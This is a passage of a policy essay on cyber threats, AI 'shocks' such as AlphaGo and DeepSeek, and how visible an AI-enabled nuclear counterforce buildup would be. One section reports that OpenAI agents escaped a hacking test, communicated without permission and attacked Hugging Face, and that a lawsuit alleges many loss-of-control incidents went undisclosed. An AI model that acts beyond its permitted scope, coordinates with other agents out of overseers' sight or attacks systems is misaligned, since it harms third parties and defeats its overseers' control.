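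Newer evidence favors Dragos. In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen reported that Volt Typhoon had come to rely more on another covert network after the FBI's operation. They had notified hundreds of victims, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The National Security Agency's verdict now looks premature. Still, the victims included universities and technology firms, so the number notified doesn't measure how many places China could leave without power or water.

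Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told a House subcommittee in April that China was conducting "operational preparation of the battlefield" while the United States appeared to be reducing its investment in cyber defense (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026).

### Why intrusions rarely force a decision

A cyber intruder who is only preparing for an attack leaves power and water service running, so the public sees nothing comparable to the newspaper pictures of domes at China's desert silo fields. In November 2023, the small electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned from an FBI phone call that the hacking group Volt Typhoon was in its network. The group had been there for about 300 days, and the utility's customers had noticed nothing.

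Intrusions are also easy to deny. In 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity agency claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang and that American agencies had invented its link to Beijing. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that, at a private meeting that December, Chinese officials had hinted that the intrusions were a response to American support for Taiwan. Even when the culprit is clear, the purpose may not be, since the same access can serve spying or sabotage. Investigators inferred that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because many of its victims had little worth stealing. In the first hours of an outage, even experts may not know whether it was caused by an attack, as a former acting head of CISA told Brest (2026) in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions*.

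Much of the evidence stays secret. The government has not published a full list of Volt Typhoon's victims, and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about breaches. Publishing what investigators have found would also show the intruders which methods to abandon. The public therefore has to trust officials about the danger, much as it had to trust Eisenhower that there was no missile gap. Analysts could count missile silos, but Lumen's researchers warned that their observations did not cover all of Volt Typhoon's activity. An AI-driven gain in counterforce could be even harder to discover, because much of it would be on the builder's own computers rather than the rival's.

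Finally, the cost of prevention is immediate, while the harm is only potential. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. The agency withdrew the order in October 2023, five months after the disclosure of Volt Typhoon.

Attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 caused visible harm. Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water and began running equipment by hand. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread disruption. Officials suspected Iran but had not definitively attributed the attacks by early August, according to Ynet's *Iran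 suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026).

In response, two Democratic senators introduced a bill on August 10 to set security standards for water utilities, an idea that Republicans and the industry have long fought (Willson, 2026, *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House group proposed a $100 million pilot program in September to give infrastructure operators free access to advanced AI models. A few months is too short to judge Congress, but so far visible harm has not overcome the old objections to regulation.

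These attacks may also have drawn attention away from the larger danger. Segal and Ferren (2026), in *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, argue that Iran's operations show how vulnerable American networks are but not the full threat to infrastructure.

### Do incidents add up?

The threshold model assumes that unanswered signals accumulate until a government acts. But repeated shocks might instead wear out the public's attention, which *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) calls narrative numbing. The study used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Interest was significantly lower for hurricanes during and after the pandemic. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic's flood of information and misinformation, along with political polarization.

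This is thin evidence that people grow numb to cyberattacks. Six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in how many people they threaten. People may also have started looking for news outside Google. Searches also measure public attention rather than policy, and legislators can act on a problem that few voters are looking up.

Numbing, if real, would greatly change the model's results. In the earlier example, a threat that supplied a signal of 0.5 a year passed the threshold of 3 in year seven. If people felt each year's signal only 90 percent as strongly as the one before, the total would pass 3 in year nine. At 83 percent or less, it would never reach 3, however long the threat continued. The same arithmetic applies if people feel each new signal in full but forget a fixed share of the total every year.

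Surveys suggest that public reactions to cyberattacks depend on people's beliefs and experience as well as on the number of incidents. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, questioned the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that they interpreted the attack to fit what they already believed about the threat. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Understanding public reactions to cybersecurity incidents* attributes strong reactions to severe incidents partly to people's lack of experience with them. If that is right, reactions should weaken as such incidents become familiar.

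By late 2026 cyber intrusions were very familiar. Hackers hit hundreds of companies and institutions in what became known as "Black October". *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) says that in November news organizations reported breaches at the Air Force's main cloud computing platform and in unclassified systems of several intelligence agencies. It was unclear who had broken into the Air Force platform or whether they had taken anything.

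The statistics did not give politicians a clear trend to act on either. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, found that criminals listed about 40 percent more ransomware victims in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. But a count of data breaches in the first half of the year fell by about 10 percent. In one large breach, the attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400.

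The 2022 reporting law is the best evidence that the pressure to act can build up over several incidents, because it followed two very different incidents and a war. But the law is modest and mainly requires that the government be told about incidents. The record suggests that incidents create some pressure, but that it fades quickly when a measure would impose costs on companies and towns.

### Growth without a disaster

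There is a good case that governments have adapted to cyber threats without a catastrophe. The United States created Cyber Command, its military headquarters for cyber operations, in 2009. It founded CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, in 2018 and created the post of national cyber director in the White House in 2021. Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in 2016, the year before the WannaCry ransomware attack. Neither government waited for a cyberattack that killed large numbers of people. Better defenses may be one reason no such attack has happened, though nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

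The modest response may also have been about right. The attack Panetta warned of has still not happened, so a government that had spent heavily to prepare for it in 2012 might have repeated the mistake of the missile gap. The harm from cyberattacks so far has justified steadily improving defenses more than mobilizing.

This case is weaker for Volt Typhoon, because past harm is a poor guide to what a state could do in a war. Shocks also contributed to some of the growth. A foreign intrusion into classified military networks in 2008 helped persuade the Pentagon to create Cyber Command, although the Pentagon kept the intrusion secret for nearly two years. An event can thus focus officials without the public knowing about it, as long as the victim finds the intruder.

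Growth has also been easiest inside government, where agencies gain staff and budgets from it. It has been much slower at water utilities, where towns and their customers would have to pay. Some of the growth was easy to reverse. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and was only about to fill hundreds of vacancies in September 2026 (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in 2025. In November 2026 industry groups were still asking Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

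## What AI shocks have changed in policy, 2016–2026

Companies usually announce their progress in AI. Two such announcements have drawn comparisons with Sputnik, and two safety alarms in 2026 led people to talk of warning shots. The four events had some influence on industrial policy, export controls or the debate over safety law, but much less on defense. None visibly changed how a government protects its nuclear forces.

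| Event | Claim made for it | Already under way | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March 2016) and Ke Jie (May 2017) | China's "Sputnik moment" | AI in Chinese industrial policy since 2015 | National AI plan, July 2017 |
| DeepSeek releases R1 (January 2025) | "AI's Sputnik moment" | American chip controls since 2022 | Bans on government devices; chip rules that tightened and loosened |
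| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | A "warning shot" | Voluntary federal access to new models | Senate inquiries and two lawsuits |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic (September 2026) | AI companies are gambling with people's lives | A bipartisan bill announced in July | More pressure on Congress; an accord between the White House and industry |

### AlphaGo and China's national plan

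In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game from China. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. That July China's State Council, or cabinet, published a national plan for making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion.

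Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, popularized the link between these events in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He compared the matches to Sputnik and the plan to President Kennedy's call for a moon landing.

The match against Ke Jie cannot have prompted the plan, because it ended six weeks before the date on the document, too little time for Chinese ministries to agree on targets running to 2030. Lee Sedol's defeat came sixteen months before the plan, and there is some testimony that it mattered. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that two professors who advised the government said the defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

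But AI was already on the government's agenda. In July 2015 the State Council had made it one of eleven areas in its Internet Plus policy. China's Five-Year Plan also called for breakthroughs in AI. The legislature approved that plan on March 16, 2016, the day after the last game against Lee, but the government had submitted the draft before the first game. In May 2016, four agencies issued a three-year AI program to carry out the 2015 policy. Chinese planners also had an American example to follow in two White House reports on AI policy, published in October 2016. AlphaGo probably made China's national AI plan more ambitious and brought it forward, but China would very likely have had one anyway.

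The evidence that AlphaGo influenced military thinking is stronger than the evidence that later events did. The analyst Elsa Kania found in 2017 that Chinese strategists had taken a close interest in the matches because a machine had beaten people at a game that, like war, rewards planning and deception. The July plan called for AI to support military command, war games and weapons. But Chinese strategists were also studying the Pentagon's AI projects, and they were interested in AlphaGo mainly for what it suggested about improving command decisions, not about finding or protecting nuclear forces.

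Washington then took China's plan as a warning. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021 that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. The commission did address nuclear weapons, but its main recommendation on them was to affirm that only humans could authorize their use.

### DeepSeek and the price of a model

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed about as well as some of the best American ones at mathematics and programming. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's American store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

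A cost estimate that had been public for almost a month alarmed investors most. In December DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million to train the earlier model on which it built R1. The figure covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the trend of falling prices. He competed with DeepSeek and wanted tighter chip controls, but the trend he described was real. Most investors and politicians had not followed it until a stock market crash drew their attention.

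The Trump administration had announced its largest measures before the alarm over DeepSeek. Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centers, became public on January 21, six days before the crash. On January 23, Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan. The action plan, published in July, included measures to encourage American companies to release models that anyone could download and to have officials evaluate Chinese models. DeepSeek probably influenced those parts.

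The effect of DeepSeek's R1 on export controls is harder to judge, because politicians drew opposite lessons from it. Some thought it proved that the controls had failed, others that they needed to be tighter. The administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December approved the more powerful H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license. That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. It acted after a spying scandal at Nvidia, nearly two years after R1. Trade talks and scandals explain these changes at least as well as R1 does.

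In defense, the main result was a set of bans. The U.S. Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's products, and the defense law for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to keep them off its systems. These rules protected military data from a Chinese company but did not address the possibility that cheaper AI might help a military find an opponent's missiles.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) dates the incident to July 7–13. About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 of them attacked the platform.

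The Hugging Face hack fits the definition of a focusing event well. It was sudden and unfamiliar, and it revealed a possible harm much larger than the actual one, since Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. Yet *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on July 23 that the first federal response was to monitor the situation.

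Congress took longer. In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, called the company's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Hawley chaired a hearing on September 30, ten weeks after the disclosure. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told the senators that recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that the world might be less lucky next time. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged Congress to consider making developers liable without proof of fault when their agents injure people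 or damage critical infrastructure.

The senators' concern soon competed with their fear of China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters of Michigan worried that slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let autonomous agents operate unchecked. Some senators thus saw an event that exposed weak controls at an American company as another reason to keep up the pace.

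The courts offered a quicker route than legislation. On September 29 a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The company called the case "completely without merit". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

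The state's complaint relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on rules written for AI. It asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the business-practices law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though it would be far higher if the court counted every misled user. The court-ordered changes Bonta seeks could matter more than the money. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed findings.

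The federal plan ready at the time of the break-in was voluntary. Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, after Anthropic's Mythos model revealed serious weaknesses in widely used software. An earlier draft included a request for access to advanced models 90 days before release, but the final version cut the notice to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order did not compel companies to share information about their models.

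Pipeline regulators could act quickly after the Colonial shutdown, but the administration had no mandatory rules ready for advanced AI and little desire for any. On September 29 it announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised cooperation with companies as preferable to regulation (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under an executive order that Trump signed the same day, the federal government had to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, and his science adviser had 60 days to propose how the law should define it (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

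### A resignation as a public event

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on September 8 that he was leaving because he feared that his company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. A CNBC report, republished in Chinese by 华侨网 as *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026), adds that other employees of the two companies then echoed his view that AI might kill everyone. On September 5, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep improving so fast.

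Coxon's resignation, like Rock Hudson's death from AIDS, gave the public a way to grasp a danger that experts had already described, though it revealed no new weapon or accident. The resignation also gained force from the break-in, which people could cite as evidence that AI companies were losing control. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, mentioned both the resignations and the models breaking out of laboratories when she called on Congress to act. Hawley used the new warnings of extinction to support an inquiry into the break-in.

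In July, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already announced plans for the FRONTIER Act, which would create a framework for deploying advanced models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic bill that would halt advanced AI development until the government had set safety rules. Under Kingdon's theory, the milder, bipartisan bill should gain more from the alarm, but both bills needed support from President Trump, who rejected the alarm's premise. Asked on September 10 whether he feared human extinction, Trump said he was not worried at all and that his concern was losing the AI race to China. He also called worries about AI safety a hoax, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

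Three months is too soon to judge these bills, since Congress took more than a year to pass an oil spill law even after the Exxon Valdez. But the proposals, lawsuits and hearings that followed the break-in and the resignations were all about whether companies could control their own systems. That is a different danger from a rival government using well-controlled AI to find submarines, and none of them addressed military targeting.

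### Beijing's warnings

On July 24, three days after OpenAI announced the break-in, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (“Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?”). Zhong presented the incident as proof that the American approach, which leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, could end badly, and called for keeping AI under human control. President Xi Jinping had set out much the same position at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, so the break-in illustrated a policy that Beijing had already adopted.

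The journal went further in November, when it published Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. Qing Yuan warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of self-improvement, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

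It is uncertain whether the essay marks a change in policy. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing AI development. But the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording was probably not a mistake. The proposed remedies were cautious. A companion article from 求是网, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends that countries first build trust on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

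Qing Yuan's list of military dangers includes autonomous weapons, command systems that leave less time to decide, and algorithmic errors that could quickly escalate a conflict, but not threats to nuclear forces. This omission is weak evidence of what Chinese planners think, since Beijing also kept quiet about its missile silos while building them.

### Human control and surviving forces

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump had dismissed the whole subject in September. The break-in and the public alarm may have contributed to his change of position, but China's short record of the meeting gives little detail. The idea was not new, since President Biden and Xi had agreed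 in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Specialists have also paid much attention to AI in the chain of command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that using AI there offers benefits as well as risks. The danger of a machine starting a war is real, and a rule requiring human control addresses it directly. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) contends that AI had brought the United States and China close to war, and that the technology industry was too absorbed in imaginary doomsdays to notice. If so, the event most obviously relevant to nuclear weapons drew far less attention than one researcher's resignation.

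In 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly linked recent progress in AI to the survivability of nuclear forces. Officials may well discuss the link in secret, but secret assessments put little pressure on legislatures and give rival governments nothing to negotiate about.

Since 2016, governments have learned from AI shocks to watch for new models, chip shipments, agents that escape their tests and employees who quit in protest. Most of these signs come from companies, which have commercial or legal reasons to disclose them. DeepMind staged AlphaGo's matches for an audience, and OpenAI itself announced the break-in. A military has no such reason to publish the results of a program that gets slightly better each year at finding mobile missiles. Such a program would not break the rule Bessent described, because a system could locate every launcher in a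 country and still let a president decide whether to fire.

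## What rivals would see of an AI-driven counterforce buildup

A government that used AI to improve its counterforce would build satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors, which rivals could see and count. It would also write software to find targets in the data these machines collect, but rivals would learn little about how well it worked. They would probably know that a buildup was under way, but not whether it had made a disarming strike possible.

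| Part of the buildup | What outsiders could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Software that searches imagery for mobile launchers | Contracts and job advertisements | How many launchers it finds and how often it is wrong |
| Software that combines data from ocean sensors | Cable-laying ships and some of the sensors | How long it can follow a submarine |
| Cyber access to command systems | Nothing, unless the victim finds the intruder | Which systems would fail, and for how long |
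| Radar satellites | Launches, orbits and budgets | How many passes produce a usable sighting |
| Underwater drones | Factories, sea trials and drones that break down | How many are at sea and what they are following |
| Missile interceptors | Launches, flight tests and budgets | How fast the system reacts and how well it ignores decoys |

### Hardware in public view

The United States is developing satellites to track moving targets on the ground, including mobile missile launchers, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit*. In July 2026 the nominee to lead the Space Force called tracking from orbit a top priority (Wolfe 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*). By September the service had set up its first unit to do this, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space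 Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* (2026). The Space Force has also announced an award for satellites that should be tracking aircraft by 2028. A Chinese analyst could learn all of this from press releases and the trade press.

A particular satellite's purpose is less obvious. A Space Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2025) that the first satellites dedicated to tracking ground targets would not launch until 2028, and that some earlier ones could help but "were built primarily for other missions". The National Reconnaissance Office, which develops and operates American spy satellites, began launching a new fleet in 2024 and soon had nearly 200 in orbit (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*). By May 2026 it had hundreds, and the agency said they were supporting a new sensing and targeting mission (Machi, 2026,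 *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*). Observers could count the launches but relied on the agency to confirm the mission.

In 2021, MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* estimated that tracking mobile launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The American fleet now has several times that many satellites, but they carry a mix of instruments, and the public doesn't know how many have a suitable radar.

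A state could also hide some hardware among commercial satellites. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that Starlink internet satellites already cover most of the world and have sensitive receivers. They lack only a way to send strong radar pulses. A later generation could include one, or another transmitter could send the pulses. He concedes that this capability might not stay secret.

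Interceptors in space would be much harder to hide. Each has to hit a missile while the missile's engines are still burning, and at any moment most of the fleet is too far away to do that. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) calculate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a useful defense would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the missiles it had to stop. In low orbits they would last about five years, so the owner would have to replace about a fifth of them every year. The first strike that Pimpale describes relies on around 100,000 interceptors, about ten times the number of Starlink satellites. Keeping that many in orbit would take about 20,000 replacements a year.

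Faster command software would extend the reach of even this very visible weapon. The time an interceptor has to reach its target is the missile's burn time minus the time the defense needs to detect the launch, assess it and release the interceptor. Stein and colleagues consider release times from 45 seconds down to 15. A 15-second release would require highly automated command software and leave people practically no time to decide. Russia's mobile Topol missile burns for about 180 seconds. At 4 kilometers a second, an interceptor could reach a Topol 540 kilometers away with a 45-second release and 660 kilometers away with a 15-second release. Each interceptor could then cover about 50% more area, with no change in the number in orbit.

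### What the software would hide

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. If AI suddenly got much better at sorting that material, he said, other countries might not know. The new fuze for the W76 warhead appeared in budget documents, but an intelligence agency has no reason to publish the error rate of software that recognizes trucks.

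That error rate could decide whether an attack was feasible. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads among a million other heavy trucks. A program that detects 95 percent of the launchers and misidentifies one in 1,000 of the other trucks reports 95 real launchers and 1,000 false ones. Nobody could plan an attack from that list. A later version that misidentifies only one truck in 100,000 reports the same 95 launchers and 10 false ones, but looks identical from outside.

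Submarines pose a harder problem, because better software cannot make up for sensors that are too far away. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it at ten times the range takes a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive. Pimpale cites a Chinese detector from 2017 with a range of about six kilometers. Covering a million square kilometers of sea at that range would take nearly 9,000 detectors, even with no overlap. Software can combine faint magnetic, acoustic and radar traces that would mean little separately, but sensors still have to pick them up. Satellites with lasers could search faster, to a depth of about 200 meters in clear weather. Pimpale thinks building a fleet of them would reveal its purpose, because they would be useful mainly for finding submarines.

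Cyber access to a rival's command systems is the best hidden part of such a buildup and the least dependable. The attacker would have to stay inside well-guarded networks until the day of the attack, and the victim could fix the vulnerability that let the attacker in at any time, without knowing how important it was. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker could not test its malware on the real networks, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practice on a model built from incomplete knowledge.

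The attacker would therefore be unsure of its own abilities. Lalwani suggests imagining an official who tells the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably doubt it. To judge the danger, a rival would need to know how good the system was and how far the president trusted it, and satellite images can't show either.

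### Ten small improvements

A simple example shows how gradual gains in software could add up. A mobile launcher drives at 60 kilometers an hour. Radar satellites pass over every six minutes, but their software recognizes the launcher in only about one pass in ten, so it spots the launcher about once an hour. By the next sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometers of where it was last seen, an area of about 11,300 square kilometers. Each of ten software releases then cuts the interval between sightings by a fifth.

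| Releases | Minutes between sightings | Area the launcher could be in (square kilometers) | Area if a warhead takes 10 more minutes to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 11,300 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 38 | 4,600 | 7,400 |
| 4 | 25 | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| 6 | 16 | 780 | 2,100 |
| 8 | 10 | 320 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 6 | 130 | 850 |

No single release looks decisive. The first cuts the search area by about 4,100 square kilometers and the last by only about 70, so the gains seem to shrink just as they begin to matter. If one warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere within three kilometers, covering the area in the third column would take about 400 warheads per launcher at the start and five at the end. For 100 launchers, the total would fall from about 40,000 warheads, which is more than any country has, to about 500.

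No new satellite has gone up in the meantime. Before the first release, a rival could have worked out the six-minute passes from the satellites' orbits, but not whether the software was using one pass in ten or nine in ten.

The example leaves out many factors, including flight time in the last column. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could reach most inland targets within about ten minutes, during which the launcher could drive another ten kilometers. Because of that movement, an attacker would need about 30 warheads per launcher even after the tenth release, or 3,000 for 100 launchers. The attacker would need fewer if the launcher stayed on a road. On a single road with no junctions, the launcher could be anywhere along about 33 kilometers when the warhead arrived, and six warheads would cover that stretch.

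Cover and decoys help the defender, probably by more. When a launcher drives into a long tunnel, the attacker loses track of it, and the area it could be in starts growing again. One convincing decoy for every launcher doubles the number of warheads an attacker needs, and false detections add further targets. Pimpale writes that a defender could, within a few months, cover patrol roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and cloth, which blocks cameras. MacDonald also concluded that cheap countermeasures would defeat radar tracking. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese physicist Li Bin doubted that a proposed American radar system could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if their crews took fairly simple precautions, but he thought the size of the American arsenal still put the missiles at risk.

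Launcher tracking also matters less in a surprise attack than in a crisis. In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, where an attacker can hit them without tracking them. Tracking software becomes important once a rival is worried enough to send its launchers out.

### How large the projects would have to be

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defense loses any spending race. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork for military hardware and cut its cost roughly tenfold. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side with better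 AI could afford satellites, drones and interceptors on a scale nobody has attempted.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. In the accounts of two American launch companies, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production and launch 31 to 51 percent. If AI eliminated all spending on research and administration, costs would fall only by a factor of about two to three. A tenfold cut would also require reducing the cost of production and launch by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale answers that production includes much office work, and that many components are expensive because of design and testing, not materials. A star tracker, which determines a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Even so, producing and launching 100,000 interceptors would still require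 physical work such as welding and fuelling.

Pimpale is more confident that AI will speed up software development than that it will speed up mass production, which depends partly on unwritten know-how. If software advances faster than manufacturing, more of the buildup will be in software, which rivals cannot see.

Pimpale agrees that rivals would notice the megaprojects and react before they were complete. He compares them to THAAD, a missile defense system that the United States placed in South Korea against North Korean missiles. China objected strongly, arguing that the system's equipment might help tell real Chinese warheads from decoys. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large lead in AI could build the network for finding submarines in two to four years. A new submarine would take at least five to seven years, even with AI doing most of the design, so he thinks the rival could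 see the danger and still respond too late.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think defenders have the advantage. Many countermeasures need no advanced AI. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys, and an army can drive its launchers faster or move them under cloud. The attacker has to overcome all of these at once, across submarines, launchers and silos, in an operation it can never fully rehearse. A single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could be a catastrophe for the attacker if even one submarine survived.

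The two sides disagree mainly about how much certainty an attacker needs. In Pimpale's account, an attacker can miss a few weapons because interceptors would stop them. Winter-Levy doubts that any interceptor system would be good enough, but he also describes damage limitation, which has long been part of American policy. It treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government that thinks this way might value a capability that is only 90 percent effective, at least as leverage in a crisis. A rival therefore has reason to worry well before a disarming strike is certain to work.

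*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position. It argues that rivals kept up with past advances in missiles because each was small and arrived slowly, and that AI could bring larger, faster advances that are harder to match. But it points out that missile defenses take years to build. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome was three years, enough time for a rival to add warheads. It concludes that the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, because China has a strong AI industry, but that Russia might fall behind.

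OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the U.S. Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, and sensing would already be about 50 years beyond what planners would have expected by the time that submarine retired. At that rate, 20 years of ordinary progress would take two years, which makes Stefanick's forecast that missile submarines will stay hard to destroy for 20 years look less reassuring.

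The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and concerns scientific knowledge. Somebody would still have to put the sensors in the water, and Stefanick notes that the same technology can help protect submarines. The OpenAI paper elsewhere raises a question more useful to a rival's intelligence service, which is whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data center that outsiders can hardly observe. Rivals could watch the many people and large sums of money that military science used to require, but they would see much less of a breakthrough made by a few people with a large computer.

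A country is unlikely to complete a disarming capability without building hardware that rivals would notice. More plausibly, it would build the hardware openly for other reasons, such as tracking tanks or defending against North Korea, and software would then make that hardware far more dangerous than it was when rivals first assessed it.

### What could bring it into the open

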